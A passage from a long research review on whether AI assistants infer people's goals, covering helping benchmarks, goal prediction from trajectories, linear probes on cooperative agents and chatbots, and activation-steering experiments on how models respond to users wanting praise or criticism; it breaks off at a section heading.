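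Twelve people then took the place of the simulated person in four of the household tasks. The untrained Qwen model sped them up by 2.6%, the trained one by 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash by 23.4%. The standard errors, at over 6 points, are too large to rank the last two, but the results show that the benefit doesn't depend on a simulated person's habits.

The models in this study still write down the person's goal, because the planner needs it as input. The speed-up therefore measures whether a self-report is accurate and stable enough to act on. It doesn't show that the model would use the goal without being asked to state it. A researcher could test that by having the same model choose the helper's next move directly and comparing the two speed-ups.

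### Knowing when to do nothing

A good helper also has to recognise when the person doesn't need help. *MindHelper*, by Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), tests this in simulated homes. In one scene, David doesn't know that the apple is in the refrigerator. While he is busy with something else, his mistake does no harm and the robot should do nothing. Once he starts looking for the apple and can't find it, the robot should bring it to him.

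The researchers report how often the robot steps in at the right time in episodes that require help, and how often it does nothing throughout in episodes that don't. They also average the two rates, so a robot that never acts scores 50%.

Most of the models tested averaged close to 50%, the score for doing nothing. OneThinker, a model for reasoning about video, never stepped in, so it scored 0% on the episodes that called for help and 100% on the others. GPT-5.4 stepped in at the right time in 10.6% of the episodes that called for help and stayed out of 99.5% of the others, for an average of 55.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 43.3%, worse than doing nothing, because it never stepped in at the right time and sometimes interfered when it shouldn't have. Nearly every model would have looked considerate if scored only on the episodes that didn't call for help.

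The researchers' system, MindClaw, keeps a table of where each object is and where each person believes it to be. It stepped in at the right time in about 36% of the episodes that required help and averaged 67.8%. But it completed only 14.4% of the tasks, so a robot can detect that somebody needs help and still fail to provide it. Without the table, the average fell to 61.4% and the system completed no tasks. The system clearly depends on this record of people's beliefs, but the researchers built the record into it, so the result is little evidence of whether a model such as GPT-5.4 keeps a similar record internally.

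### Recordings of real people

In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 54 novices working on open-ended tasks in ten programs, including Photoshop and Excel. The participants said aloud what they were doing and thinking. The models received 32 still frames from each clip, without the sound. They had to pick the user's immediate goal from four options, decide whether the user needed help, and pick the most suitable help from another four.

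The right answers come indirectly from the participants' commentary. Gemini-2.5-Pro used it to draft the labels and the wrong options, and people then checked them, discarding about 11% of the questions about goals and 21% of those about help. Gemini-2.5-Pro was also one of the eight models tested, all of which date from 2024 or 2025.

The models picked the right goal in 44% to 71% of clips, compared with 25% for guessing. They were much worse at picking which of nine states the user was in, such as exploring options or feeling frustrated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 44.6%, and the models often mistook frustration for steady progress. Telling them the user's state raised their accuracy on goals by only one or two points.

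For the questions about help, the researchers also told the models both the state and the goal. The table gives the results for four of the eight models.

| Model | Does the user need help? Video only | With state | With state and goal | Which help? Video only | With state | With state and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.5% | 58.6% | 59.4% | 55.0% | 62.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.8% | 84.7% | 82.4% | 52.7% | 57.0% | 79.7% |
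| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 46.0% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 34.4% | 35.4% | 35.3% | 23.7% | 29.2% | 73.9% |

Users needed help in 66% of the clips, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 66%. Given just the video, Gemini-2.5-Pro was the only one of the eight models to beat that. Claude detected only 9% of the cases where users needed help, a failure similar to that of the robots that never moved in *MindHelper*.

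The user's state was more useful for judging whether they needed help, while their goal was far more useful for deciding what help to give. This makes sense, since you can see that a frustrated person is stuck without knowing what they are trying to make. InternVideo2.5-8B did no better than guessing with the video alone, but reached 74% after reading a description of the state and goal. The size of that improvement may be misleading, because the written goal and the correct help come from the same commentary and may share words. A test with the written goal and no video would show how much of the improvement comes from matching the text.

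The results also allow a rough check on whether the models use the goals they can recognise. When GPT-4o was given the user's state, it picked the right goal 62.6% of the time. If it had identified the goal that often while choosing help, chosen as well in those cases as when the researchers supplied the goal, and guessed in the rest, it would have scored about 59%. It scored 48.4%. The gap could mean that GPT-4o doesn't always consider the goal unless asked about it. It could also arise because the two sets of clips differ, or because a list of four goals makes the right one easier to spot.

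Cameras that people wear, for example in smart glasses, can provide similar evidence away from the screen. For *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected 3,477 recordings, 29 hours in total, from 348 participants whose goals they knew. The recordings come with sound, digital information and a history of what the person did earlier. People picked the right goal from a list 93% of the time, and the best model did so 84% of the time. The human score shows that the recordings usually contain enough evidence to identify the goal. As in the first part of *GUIDE*, though, the models only name the goal and don't help anyone achieve it.

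### How much of a path an assistant needs to see

The earlier an assistant can identify a person's goal, the more time it has to help. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) measures how early the goal becomes clear, using simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 possible destinations, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The researchers' model is given some of the pedestrian's earlier trips and part of the current one. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then predicts the destination from those estimates and the path so far.

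The table shows how often each method's first choice was correct when the pedestrians held combinations of false beliefs that hadn't occurred in training. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

| Method | 25% of path seen | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of past visits | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Neural network, current path only | 12.5% | 25.8% | 40.4% | 42.5% |
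| Doering's model | 19.4% | 34.4% | 47.9% | 51.9% |
| Bayesian formula | 24.8% | 34.0% | 48.3% | 94.4% |

Halfway through a trip, even the best method guesses wrong roughly two-thirds of the time. A helper that waits until it is nearly certain would have almost nothing left to do. This is a reason for a helper to consider several possible goals and start with help that suits more than one of them.

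The Bayesian method has an advantage because it assumes that people take nearly the shortest path, as the simulated pedestrians do. It is far more accurate than Doering's model at the end of the path, when the pedestrian has arrived. Doering's model still predicts the wrong destination almost half the time at that point because it averages over every step, so the last position has little effect on its prediction.

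These scores show how much a path reveals about a goal, but not whether a general-purpose model would infer goals without being designed to. Doering and colleagues built their model to infer goals and trained it on the true preferences, beliefs and destinations. Even so, a version that didn't estimate beliefs predicted destinations about as well in the standard tests, within one percentage point of the full model.

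### Help that needs no goal

Some assistants are useful without inferring anything about the person's goal, so a high score on a helping task doesn't prove that an assistant made any such inference.

One kind of assistant corrects movements. If a person's hand shakes on the joystick, it can steer the robot closer to how skilled operators usually move it, whatever the person is trying to do. Fu and colleagues describe several such systems and point out that they may struggle with tasks unlike those in their training.

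Another kind learns habits. If somebody makes coffee every morning at eight, a robot can put out the mug at five to eight simply because a mug usually appears at that time. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, examined two systems that predict a person's next actions and carry them out. Judged against recordings of what people in simulated households did, both looked good, with F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.68. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both unwanted actions and missed opportunities to help.

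The researchers then let the simulated person react. A language model decided whether the person would accept what the robot had done, undo it or move the object somewhere else. The scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002. The second system created extra work equal to 160% of the actions the person would normally take. A wrong action changes the room, which makes the next prediction worse, and a fixed recording can't show this effect.

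Patel and Chernova's system also groups actions into goals, such as making breakfast, and predicts those goals as well as the actions. With the same reactive person, it had an F1 of 0.39 and saved 17.7% of the person's actions. A robot given the person's future movements saved 44.4%. Comparing their system with one that predicts only actions doesn't isolate the effect of inferring goals, because theirs also learns from the actions people reject, checks whether the time is right and avoids repeating a mistake on the same day. A fairer test would add those features to the system that predicts only actions.

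A third approach is to give people more control over their surroundings. In *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment", 2020), the assistant removes obstacles so that a person can reach more places or do more things, without trying to work out which the person wants. Its experiments suggest that inferring the goal works better when the list of possible goals is short and correct. When the list was long or wrong, giving people more control could raise their success rate significantly.

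*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops the idea further, though it tests the method only on simulated people. It also warns that the method can work against goals that reduce a person's later options. For instance, someone locking up a house for the winter wouldn't want an assistant that keeps reopening the doors.

Even a study with real people and a known goal may not show why a system helped them well. Fu and colleagues had 12 participants use their robot arm and three alternatives, including SAPS, which blends the person's movements with those of a pretrained robot model. On unfamiliar tasks, SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time, while Fu's system succeeded every time by the third attempt. Fu's system had to infer the goal, but participants told SAPS theirs in words, so SAPS can't have failed because it lacked the goal. Fu's system had learned how to do the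 tasks from the participants' movements on earlier attempts, which is a more likely reason for its success. Participants were also about as fast and successful without assistance as with Fu's system, although it reduced the time they spent on the joystick.

### Obstacles and new routes

The infant experiments separated the goal of a reach from its usual path by swapping the toys. In a helping task, researchers can separate a person's goal from their habits by changing an obstacle. Suppose a person walks down the hall to the kitchen every morning, and an assistant has learned to open the hall door. Then something blocks the hall, and the person heads for the garden path, which leads both to the back of the kitchen and to a shed. An assistant that has inferred the goal should open the kitchen's back door, while one that has learned only the habit will open the hall door or do nothing.

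The formula gives this result because the probability of an action depends on the situation. Suppose the kitchen and the shed are equally likely destinations. When the hall is clear, somebody going to the kitchen might take the garden path with probability 0.1, and somebody going to the shed with probability 0.6. Seeing the person take the path then lowers the probability of the kitchen from 0.50 to 0.14. If the hall is blocked, somebody going to the kitchen might take the path with probability 0.8, while the probability for the shed stays at 0.6. Seeing the same movement now raises the probability of the kitchen from 0.50 to 0.57. An assistant that considers only the movement will draw the same conclusion in both cases.

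The reverse test keeps the route and changes the goal. If the person walks down the usual hall carrying a watering can, the assistant should turn on the tap instead of putting out a mug. In a further check, the person takes a new route by choice, with nothing in the way, so the assistant can't use an obstacle as its cue to open the other door.

An assistant that only tries to give people more options might pass the first test by opening every door. The researcher can prevent this by letting it open only one door, and can then compare its choices for people with different goals in the same house. If it opens the same door for everyone, their goals aren't affecting its help.

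Of the studies here, Doering's comes closest to testing a changed obstacle, although the researchers changed the model's estimate of a pedestrian's beliefs rather than the map. Halfway along the path, they edited that estimate to mark the pedestrian's real destination as closed and similar places as open. The predicted probability of that destination fell, though "in a complex way". They also replaced the estimated preferences with ones typical of people seeking another kind of place, such as somewhere to eat. This raised the probability of places of that kind by about 0.15 on average. These edits show that the model's predictions depend on its estimates of beliefs and preferences, as its design requires, but no assistant had to act on the changed predictions.

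The same test would work with software. Suppose a user exports a set of slides as a PDF every Friday and emails it to a colleague, and one Friday the export fails. An assistant that has learned only the sequence of clicks will suggest exporting again, while one that has inferred the purpose might offer to send a link to the slides. If the assistant doesn't offer a workaround, the researcher can tell it the purpose and try again, as with the birdhouse messages. The assistant also shouldn't have often seen people use that workaround after a failed export, because then it may be following another habit.

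## Linear probes for another party's goal

An assistant that opens the right door has probably inferred where the person is going, but its behaviour can't show whether it represents the destination internally or reacted to something that usually goes with it. A linear probe tests for such a representation by predicting the goal from the assistant's activations. An early study used probes on small networks that had learned to cooperate by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward), and a much more recent one used them on chatbots processing a user's message. The two studies share some problems, which are easier to see in the small networks.

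### Three agents and three landmarks

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) used a task in which three agents move around a 2D space and have to cover three landmarks. The reward is highest when each landmark has one agent, and collisions reduce it. Nobody assigns the landmarks and the agents can't send messages, so each agent has to choose a landmark that the others will leave free.

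Each agent's network receives 14 numbers, which give its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. It passes these through two hidden layers and outputs an acceleration. The network has no memory and doesn't receive the other agents' velocities, so its only information about them is their current relative positions. The researchers trained the agents for 100,000 episodes and recorded another 4,000. For each of the 25 time steps, they then trained a separate linear readout, which is a probe with one output per landmark, to predict from one agent's hidden layer which landmark another agent would end up covering.

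From the first hidden layer, the readout was right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It was less accurate from the second hidden layer or the raw inputs, and no better than chance from the agent's output. The raw inputs must contain all the information in the hidden layers, since the network computes the layers from them, but in a form that is harder for a linear readout to use. For example, whether a partner is closer to landmark A or landmark B depends on products of coordinates, and a linear readout can only form weighted sums. The first layer had evidently already computed some of what the readout needed.

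With the standard training method, each agent developed a favourite landmark, so a probe could score well without using the activations. In one run, among the episodes in which the agents covered all three landmarks, agent 3 finished at landmark 3 in 99% of cases, agent 1 at landmark 1 in 74% and agent 2 at landmark 2 in 75%. Always answering "landmark 3" for agent 3 would almost always have been correct in those episodes. Matiisen and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the agents in every episode. The order determines which inputs describe which partner, so an agent could no longer learn that the partner in a certain slot always goes to the same place. The scores of 50% to 70% come from agents trained in this way.

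Part of that score may still reflect the agent's own plan. The readout predicted an agent's own final landmark better than any other agent's. If the agents usually go to different landmarks, an agent's own destination leaves only two possible landmarks for each partner, and choosing between them at random would be right half the time. This could explain the scores near 50%, but not those near 70%. A researcher could check for this by comparing only episodes in which the agent itself finished at the same landmark.

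An untrained network would also have been a useful comparison. A hidden layer with random weights turns 14 numbers into 128 nonlinear mixtures, some of which may happen to make distances easier to recover with a linear readout. Matiisen and colleagues compared the hidden layers with the inputs, the outputs and random noise, but these comparisons don't rule out that possibility.

The readout beat chance at the first time step, before a partner had done anything that could reveal a goal. The network can only be predicting the goal from the layout then, as a person might guess that whoever is standing next to the window will close it. Matiisen and colleagues count this as a basic form of intention reading and accept that it is far from what people do.

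In the run described above, they also paired a trained agent with two partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving only one landmark free. For comparison, three agents trained together covered all the landmarks in 48% of episodes.

| Trained agent | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

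Agent 3 did well if its favourite landmark was free and almost always failed otherwise. These failures came from agents trained without shuffling, while the meaningful probe scores came from agents trained with it. The shuffled agents succeeded about as often with the fixed-goal partners as with each other. The study doesn't show whether they used the goal information that the probes decoded, since the researchers never altered a hidden layer to see whether the agent would change course.

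### When a network has a reason to keep track

Later work on cooperating agents suggests that whether a network represents its partner depends on what training rewards. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. The partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and how quickly they could serve. The agent could assign its partner either job, so it could do better by identifying the one the partner did faster.

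Linear probes could recover the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, they did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent spent time with the partner. They were much less accurate for an agent that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't assign the jobs. They did even worse on that agent than on one that had trained with only a single partner.

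Speed is an ability, not a goal, and here the agent sets its partner's immediate goal itself. But the result is relevant to goals because it suggests that a network may not keep information about a partner if it can't act on that information. The difference may also arise because an agent that assigns jobs can try its partner at both, and so may see better evidence. When Mon-Williams and colleagues switched partners halfway through some episodes, the agent's memory came to resemble that of agents that had worked with the new kind of partner all along, and the agent reassigned the jobs accordingly. The researchers suggest transplanting one agent's memory into another as a next step, which would come closer to testing whether the agent uses this information.

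A developer can also train a network to recognise goals directly. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) used correct labels to train a network to predict an Overcooked partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile. Their system uses these predictions to choose among several specialised ways of playing. It did better with unfamiliar partners than a single agent trained to work with everybody. Ni and colleagues argue that such an agent tends to settle on one strategy that works tolerably with all its partners, without adapting to any of them.

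A probe for intentions would surely succeed on their network, but only because the researchers put that information there. Probes are more informative about a chatbot, because it mostly learns to predict text and to write replies that people rate highly. This training doesn't require anyone to label the writers' goals, though information about them would often help with both tasks.

### Two openings and one last line

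In a July 2026 preprint, Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, applies the method to user messages. The study covers six open models from 2023 and 2024, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, and uses only synthetic messages.

Kwon took 60 objects, such as a birdhouse, and wrote eight openings for senders who want recognition and eight for senders who want an evaluation. Every message ends with a line such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The probe reads the activation at the last token, where both versions of a message have the same wording.

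The probe's accuracy at its best layer was 1.00 on all six models when tested on phrasings held out of its training, while a baseline using word counts scored at most 0.48. Probes could also decode the goal from the base versions of the models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. This suggests that models learn to distinguish such senders by training on ordinary text rather than by being rewarded for tactful replies.

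The opening of these messages nearly states the goal. In a second version, the sender never states it, and the reader has to infer it from the situation. On the second version, the probe scored 0.87 to 0.95 and word counts scored 0.65, so the vocabulary contained some information about the goal, but much less than the activations did.

The probe still distinguished the goals when Kwon trained it on one tone and tested it on the other. When both kinds of sender made an explicit request, the probe scored between 0.955 and 1.00 at its best layer on the four models tested. Word counts scored 0.69, because requests to celebrate and requests to criticise use different words.

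### What the models did with the goal

Kwon then had the models reply to the 60 senders who wanted recognition. A reply "honoured" the sender's wish if it offered no feedback, criticism or help, judged by a list of telltale phrases. The table shows how often replies did this by default and when Kwon steered the model towards "wants recognition" along the probe's direction at one layer.

| Model | Honoured by default | Honoured under steering | Layer steered |
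|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% | 30 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% | 16 of 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% | 19 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% | 41 of 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% | 22 of 32 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% | 22 of 32 |

The first three models often offered unsolicited feedback, and steering clearly reduced it. The other three usually honoured the wish already, so steering had little to correct. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Phi-3.5-mini is one of the smallest models and did best. Kwon also tested whether the first three models' internal direction for the goal lines up more closely than the other three's with the words that begin an appreciative reply. Two of them showed closer alignment, but Phi-3.5-mini showed the least of all six. Kwon reports that the result did not meet the criterion set in advance.

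The probe's accuracy and the models' failures together show that the probe doesn't just detect the model's plan for its reply. Activations just before a reply may contain such a plan, so a probe could detect "about to praise" or "about to criticise" instead of anything about the sender. The same problem arises with the agent whose own destination hints at its partners'. But Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback to about a third of the senders who wanted recognition, and the probe did not misclassify these senders as wanting criticism, as it would have if it had detected only the plan.

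The size of the failure depends on how strictly one defines it. Kwon also scored the replies with a classifier that compares each reply's overall meaning with examples of feedback and acknowledgement. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B honoured the wish 90% of the time, compared with 60% by the list of phrases. The two scores differed mostly on replies that congratulated the sender and then offered a few tips. Kwon counts these as failures, but acknowledges that a warm reader might reasonably add a gentle suggestion. Some proud builders would mind the tips and others wouldn't, and the messages had no real senders who could be asked.

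An explicit instruction in the prompt worked about as well as steering. When Kwon told Qwen2.5-3B to acknowledge what the sender had made, it honoured the sender's wish 93% of the time. Adding steering raised this to 100%. But a vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate from 65% to 45%. Kwon suggests that the model interpreted this instruction as permission to help. If so, a prompt meant only to draw a model's attention to the user's goal can change how the model acts on that goal, which is another problem for tests that ask about it.

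### How much the steering proves

Steering along a direction connected with the sender's goal can change the reply, but several details of these experiments limit what we can conclude from that.

At full strength, the vector Kwon added to Qwen2.5-3B's activation was as long as an average activation at that layer. At half strength, the model honoured 82% of the wishes, and at one and a half times full strength, its text became incoherent. The comparison with random directions is especially important because the added vector is so large.

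On 24 messages, steering Qwen2.5-7B towards "wants evaluation" produced feedback in 19 replies, and steering it towards "wants recognition" produced feedback in 3, a difference of 16. The largest difference from 48 random directions was 15. On Qwen2.5-3B, the corresponding differences were 14 and 13. Most random directions produced much smaller differences, but the learned direction only narrowly beat the best random one on these two models, and only tied with it on Llama-3.1-8B.

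Those replies were cut off at 45 tokens, or about three dozen words. When Kwon allowed 100 tokens, Llama's learned direction beat the random ones by 7 to 3, but Qwen2.5-3B's lost by 4 to 12. When steered towards recognition, Qwen2.5-3B began with an acknowledgement and then drifted back to giving feedback in 17 of 24 longer replies, compared with 3 of 24 short ones. The learned direction did not beat the random ones on all three models at either length, and the 98% for Qwen2.5-3B may reflect only how its replies begin.

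Another possible explanation is that steering only makes the model start with a word such as "Congratulations", and the rest of the reply follows from that word. Kwon tested this by removing the first sentence of each reply before scoring it. The effect was just as large on Qwen2.5-7B, so steering had changed the body of the reply too. Some of the effect remained on Llama, and none remained on Qwen2.5-3B.

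The choice of layer also inflates some results. For four of the six models, Kwon tried several layers and picked the best using the same messages that supplied the final score, which favours layers that happened to do well on those messages. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama, Kwon repeated the experiment, choosing the layer on half the messages and testing it on the other half. The improvement remained, from 70% to 100% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 53% to 87% for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B, the other model with a clear failure, had no such check, so its 95% is probably somewhat too high.

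Steering towards recognition also suppressed criticism that senders had asked for. When Kwon applied this steering to messages that requested bluntness, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% on one of the smaller Qwen models, from 80% to 12% on the other, and from 68% to 42% on Llama. This would make the method hazardous in a product, because it would hide a design's flaws from people who wanted to know them.

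The replies also don't show what the direction represents, because two explanations predict the same replies. Steering may lead the model to represent the sender as wanting recognition, and to withhold criticism for that reason. Or the direction may have nothing to do with the sender and just make feedback less likely.

Kwon answers that the two directions differ. A second probe, trained to predict whether a reply would contain feedback regardless of what the sender wanted, found a direction almost at right angles to the first. The cosine between them was 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But Kwon estimated the second direction from relatively few replies, about two-thirds of which were of one type. Errors in estimating either direction would lower the cosine, because an error in a space with thousands of dimensions will rarely point the same way as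 the direction being estimated. Two directions at right angles can also still affect the same behaviour through later layers. So a low cosine is only modest evidence that the first direction represents the goal.

### Steering one thing and measuring another

A more convincing test would measure responses that depend on the sender's goal but don't involve giving feedback. For example, the researcher could steer the model towards "wants recognition" and have it write the sender's next message after a stranger has listed three flaws in the birdhouse. If steering changes what the model represents about the sender, these messages should sound hurt more often than those written without steering. A direction that only suppresses feedback shouldn't have this effect.

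Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, used this approach for beliefs. They steered a model along the direction for one property and measured its answers about another. They tested four models that accept pictures and text, using a simulated relay in which two agents hold levers that open gates and a third has to pass through both. The agent in question can see whether the key event happens in some scenes but not in others.

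Linear probes for the agent's belief were 78% to 94% accurate. Steering the models along the probes' directions changed accuracy on questions about belief by 15 points for Qwen2-VL and 33 points for Gemma-4, but changed accuracy on questions about what the agent should do next by 0 and 5 points, respectively. Without steering, the models had nearly always given the same answer to the question about action, such as "don't release" the lever. The researchers conclude that the models represent the belief but fail to use it when choosing an action.

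These results call for caution, because the models were right in only 2% to 31% of cases where the agent had missed the event, so they seem to have answered mostly from what really happened. The probes learned to separate true statements about the agent's view from false ones, and may partly reflect whether a statement fits the scene. The researchers also scored only the chosen answer, which can hide a change in the probabilities. The study's "intent" questions are about the agent's correct next move, not what anyone is trying to achieve. Still, the design is suitable for studying goals and would help show whether Kwon's direction does more than suppress feedback.

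### Where in the network the goal takes effect

For each layer, Kwon also compared how well the activations reveal the goal and how much steering at that layer changes the replies. The table shows this comparison for some layers of two models.

| Model and layer | Probe accuracy | Wishes honoured when steered there |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no steering | | 65% |
| Layer 11 | 0.76 | 60% |
| Layer 24 | 1.00 | 67% |
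| Layer 28 | 0.99 | 100% |
| Layer 33 | 0.98 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no steering | | 57% |
| Layer 10 | 0.99 | 77% |
| Layer 14 | 1.00 | 83% |
| Layer 21 | 1.00 | 85% |
| Layer 27 | 1.00 | 87% |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the goal can be decoded perfectly at layer 24, but steering at that layer has almost no effect. Steering at layer 28 works on every message. Layer 28 is also where words that would begin an appreciative reply suddenly become more probable, according to a method that converts a middle layer's activations into next-word predictions. In Llama, the change is more gradual and comes earlier.

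Kwon interprets the results to mean that the model works out the goal first and only later connects it to the reply, and that this connection is weak in some models. The results fit that account but don't establish it because, as Kwon points out, probes often succeed at earlier layers than steering does, even for information that models use without difficulty. Testing the account would require the same comparison for a goal that the model reliably acts on. If steering became effective just as late for that goal, the delay would reflect how steering works in general and would not be evidence about this failure.

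Kwon also looked for a single component responsible for discarding the goal. Models of this type use many small units called *attention heads* to move information between tokens. Disabling any one head in the later layers rescued at most one of 16 replies, no better than disabling a head in an early layer. If a mechanism for discarding the goal exists, it is probably spread across several components.

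Researchers also haven't settled how to choose a steering direction. After the failed first attempt, Kwon switched from the difference in average activations to the probe's weights and moved to a later layer at the same time, so it isn't clear which change made steering work. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies the choice of direction for a different property, whether a model knows an answer. It tests a range of directions between the probe's weights and the difference in averages while holding the side effects of steering constant, and finds that the best direction for probing is not the best for steering.

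### Other goals

A result for one pair of goals might depend on something peculiar to praise and criticism. Kwon therefore tried two other pairs.

The first contrasted senders who want to vent with senders who want a solution. The probe scored 1.00 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.97 on Llama. Qwen's replies respected the wish to vent 70% of the time by default and 98% with steering. Llama's did so 88% of the time without steering. These results follow the same pattern as those for the birdhouse messages, but word counts alone scored 0.79, so the probe's task was easier.

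The second pair contrasted senders who wanted their difficulty heard with senders who wanted help with it. The senders never stated which they wanted. Word counts scored 0.57, while the probe scored between 0.71 and 0.86 on the six models, so the models' activations distinguished the two goals, though far from perfectly.

The replies barely distinguished the two goals. Llama offered unrequested solutions to 10% of senders who wanted support and 15% of those who wanted help. Mistral-7B showed the largest difference, with 22% and 47%. The failed steering test described earlier used Qwen2.5-3B. Steering also failed on Phi-3.5-mini, where the learned direction produced a difference of 11 replies and a random direction produced a difference of 16. Kwon therefore claims only that the goal is decodable for this pair of goals.

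This null result matters because the pair is closer to ordinary conversation than the other two. People who describe a problem rarely say whether they want sympathy or advice. Steering succeeded only for goals that the sender had stated fairly openly, so it is uncertain whether models also use goals they have to infer.

### An intention or the meaning of a sentence?

Suppose a message opens with "Please be blunt with me about this one". A model that understands English will represent a request for bluntness, and the probe may be detecting just that request. If so, the experiments show only that a model remembers the meaning of one sentence while it reads the next. To represent the sender's intention, the model would also have to attribute the wish to the right person and revise that representation if the rest of the message gave reason to.

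The comparison with word counts doesn't settle whether the probe detects intentions, because a word-counter treats "blunt" and "harsh" as unrelated and is bound to struggle when the test phrasing uses new words. A classifier that captures some word meaning, such as a small model designed to compare sentences, would be a much stricter baseline. If it did as well as the probe from the opening alone, the probe's perfect score would be little evidence that it detects intentions. The messages with unstated goals are better evidence, but a phrase in them about an upcoming publication might still suggest criticism by association.

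Attributing the wish for criticism to someone else can test whether a probe detects the sender's goal or only talk of criticism. For example, a sender might write that their sister wants blunt feedback on her birdhouse, while the sender just wants to show theirs to someone. A second message would swap the two wishes. Both messages contain the same wishes, so a probe that detects only talk of criticism should give them similar scores, while one that detects the sender's goal should separate them. Messages in which the sender considers asking for criticism and decides against it would serve the same purpose.

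A stricter design makes the goal depend on two facts together. Half of the senders explain that they like criticism while they are still working on a piece and only praise afterwards, and the other half say the reverse. Another sentence then mentions whether the birdhouse is finished. If all four combinations are equally common, neither fact on its own predicts the goal better than chance:

| Sender likes criticism | Birdhouse | Goal |
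|---|---|---|
| While working | Unfinished | Criticism |
| While working | Finished | Praise |
| Afterwards | Unfinished | Praise |
| Afterwards | Finished | Criticism |

This also partly answers the old objection that a probe might combine the facts itself. A linear probe adds up weighted evidence, and no weighted sum of these two facts is high in the first and last rows and low in the other two. If the probe succeeds on senders and wordings it hasn't seen, an earlier computation must have combined the facts. An untrained network of the same design should fail the test, and confirming that it does would rule out chance mixtures, of the kind that might help with the landmarks, as the explanation for the probe's success.

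Researchers could also vary the model's instructions while keeping the user's message the same. If an instruction to act as a demanding editor shifts the probe's reading towards "wants criticism", the probe is partly measuring the model's own role. *Mind or Message?* (2026) found a similar effect in simulated negotiations, though it measured the agents' inferences rather than their activations. It kept the transcripts of 160 negotiations fixed and changed one factor at a time. The agents' estimates of what a partner wanted changed with the agents' own stake in the outcome, although nothing about the partner had changed. Rewriting the tone of the messages had a much smaller effect.

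The agents in that study were also better at predicting what a partner said it believed than at recovering the hidden facts those statements were about. The researchers could measure the two separately because they had fixed the partner's real situation before the conversation began. Kwon's messages don't allow this, since only the text defines the sender's goal.

To separate what users want from what they request, a researcher would need users whose goals exist independently of their messages. For example, some people ask for honest criticism because it seems modest, but hope for praise. A study could establish what these users want by observing how they react to several replies, and collect earlier messages that hint at it. If the probe still outputs "wants criticism" when the model is given those earlier messages, it is tracking the request. If the probe's output shifts towards "wants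 praise", and steering the model in the same direction makes its reply gentler, that would be considerably stronger evidence that the model represents what the person wants.

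## Decoders trained to describe the model's picture of its user

Kwon's probes distinguish between two wishes the researcher named in advance. Earlier work used probes to estimate more basic facts about the user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A panel beside the chat window showed the estimates and updated them as the conversation went on. Users could correct an estimate, and the system then steered the model to match.

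The probes were trained on synthetic conversations based on stereotypes. In a talk, Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, said the probe for socioeconomic status was 97% accurate. The system was less accurate with real people. When 19 participants tried it, its estimates were right 78% of the time after six turns, and less often for women. The participants liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased replies and made them feel more in control.

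Viegas also asked what such a probe detects. If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy. It may be detecting something about the user, or only the mention of a Rolls-Royce. A message from a chauffeur who drives someone else's Rolls-Royce would help distinguish these possibilities, much like the message about a sister who wants blunt feedback.

An estimate of this kind is useful only if it updates when the user changes. A small experiment posted online tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, using synthetic conversations in which a user of a different age takes over after two messages. In 48 conversations the first user announced the change, for example by writing that their mother was taking over the computer, and in another 48 nobody mentioned it. A probe's estimate of the user's age group changed almost immediately when the change was announced, but otherwise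 took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age. When the experimenter asked the model directly, it answered "child" for most users of every age.

A reader of the post objected that the probe may have relied on the topic and on a prompt the experimenter had added. Both are possible. In one conversation, the user changes from a child with a pirate teddy bear to an adult who needs a memo about deadlines, so a probe that detected only the topic would register the change just as fast. The experimenter trained the probe on activations at the end of an added sentence, "I think the age of this user is", which could prompt the model to infer an age that it might not have inferred otherwise.

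### Putting questions to a second model

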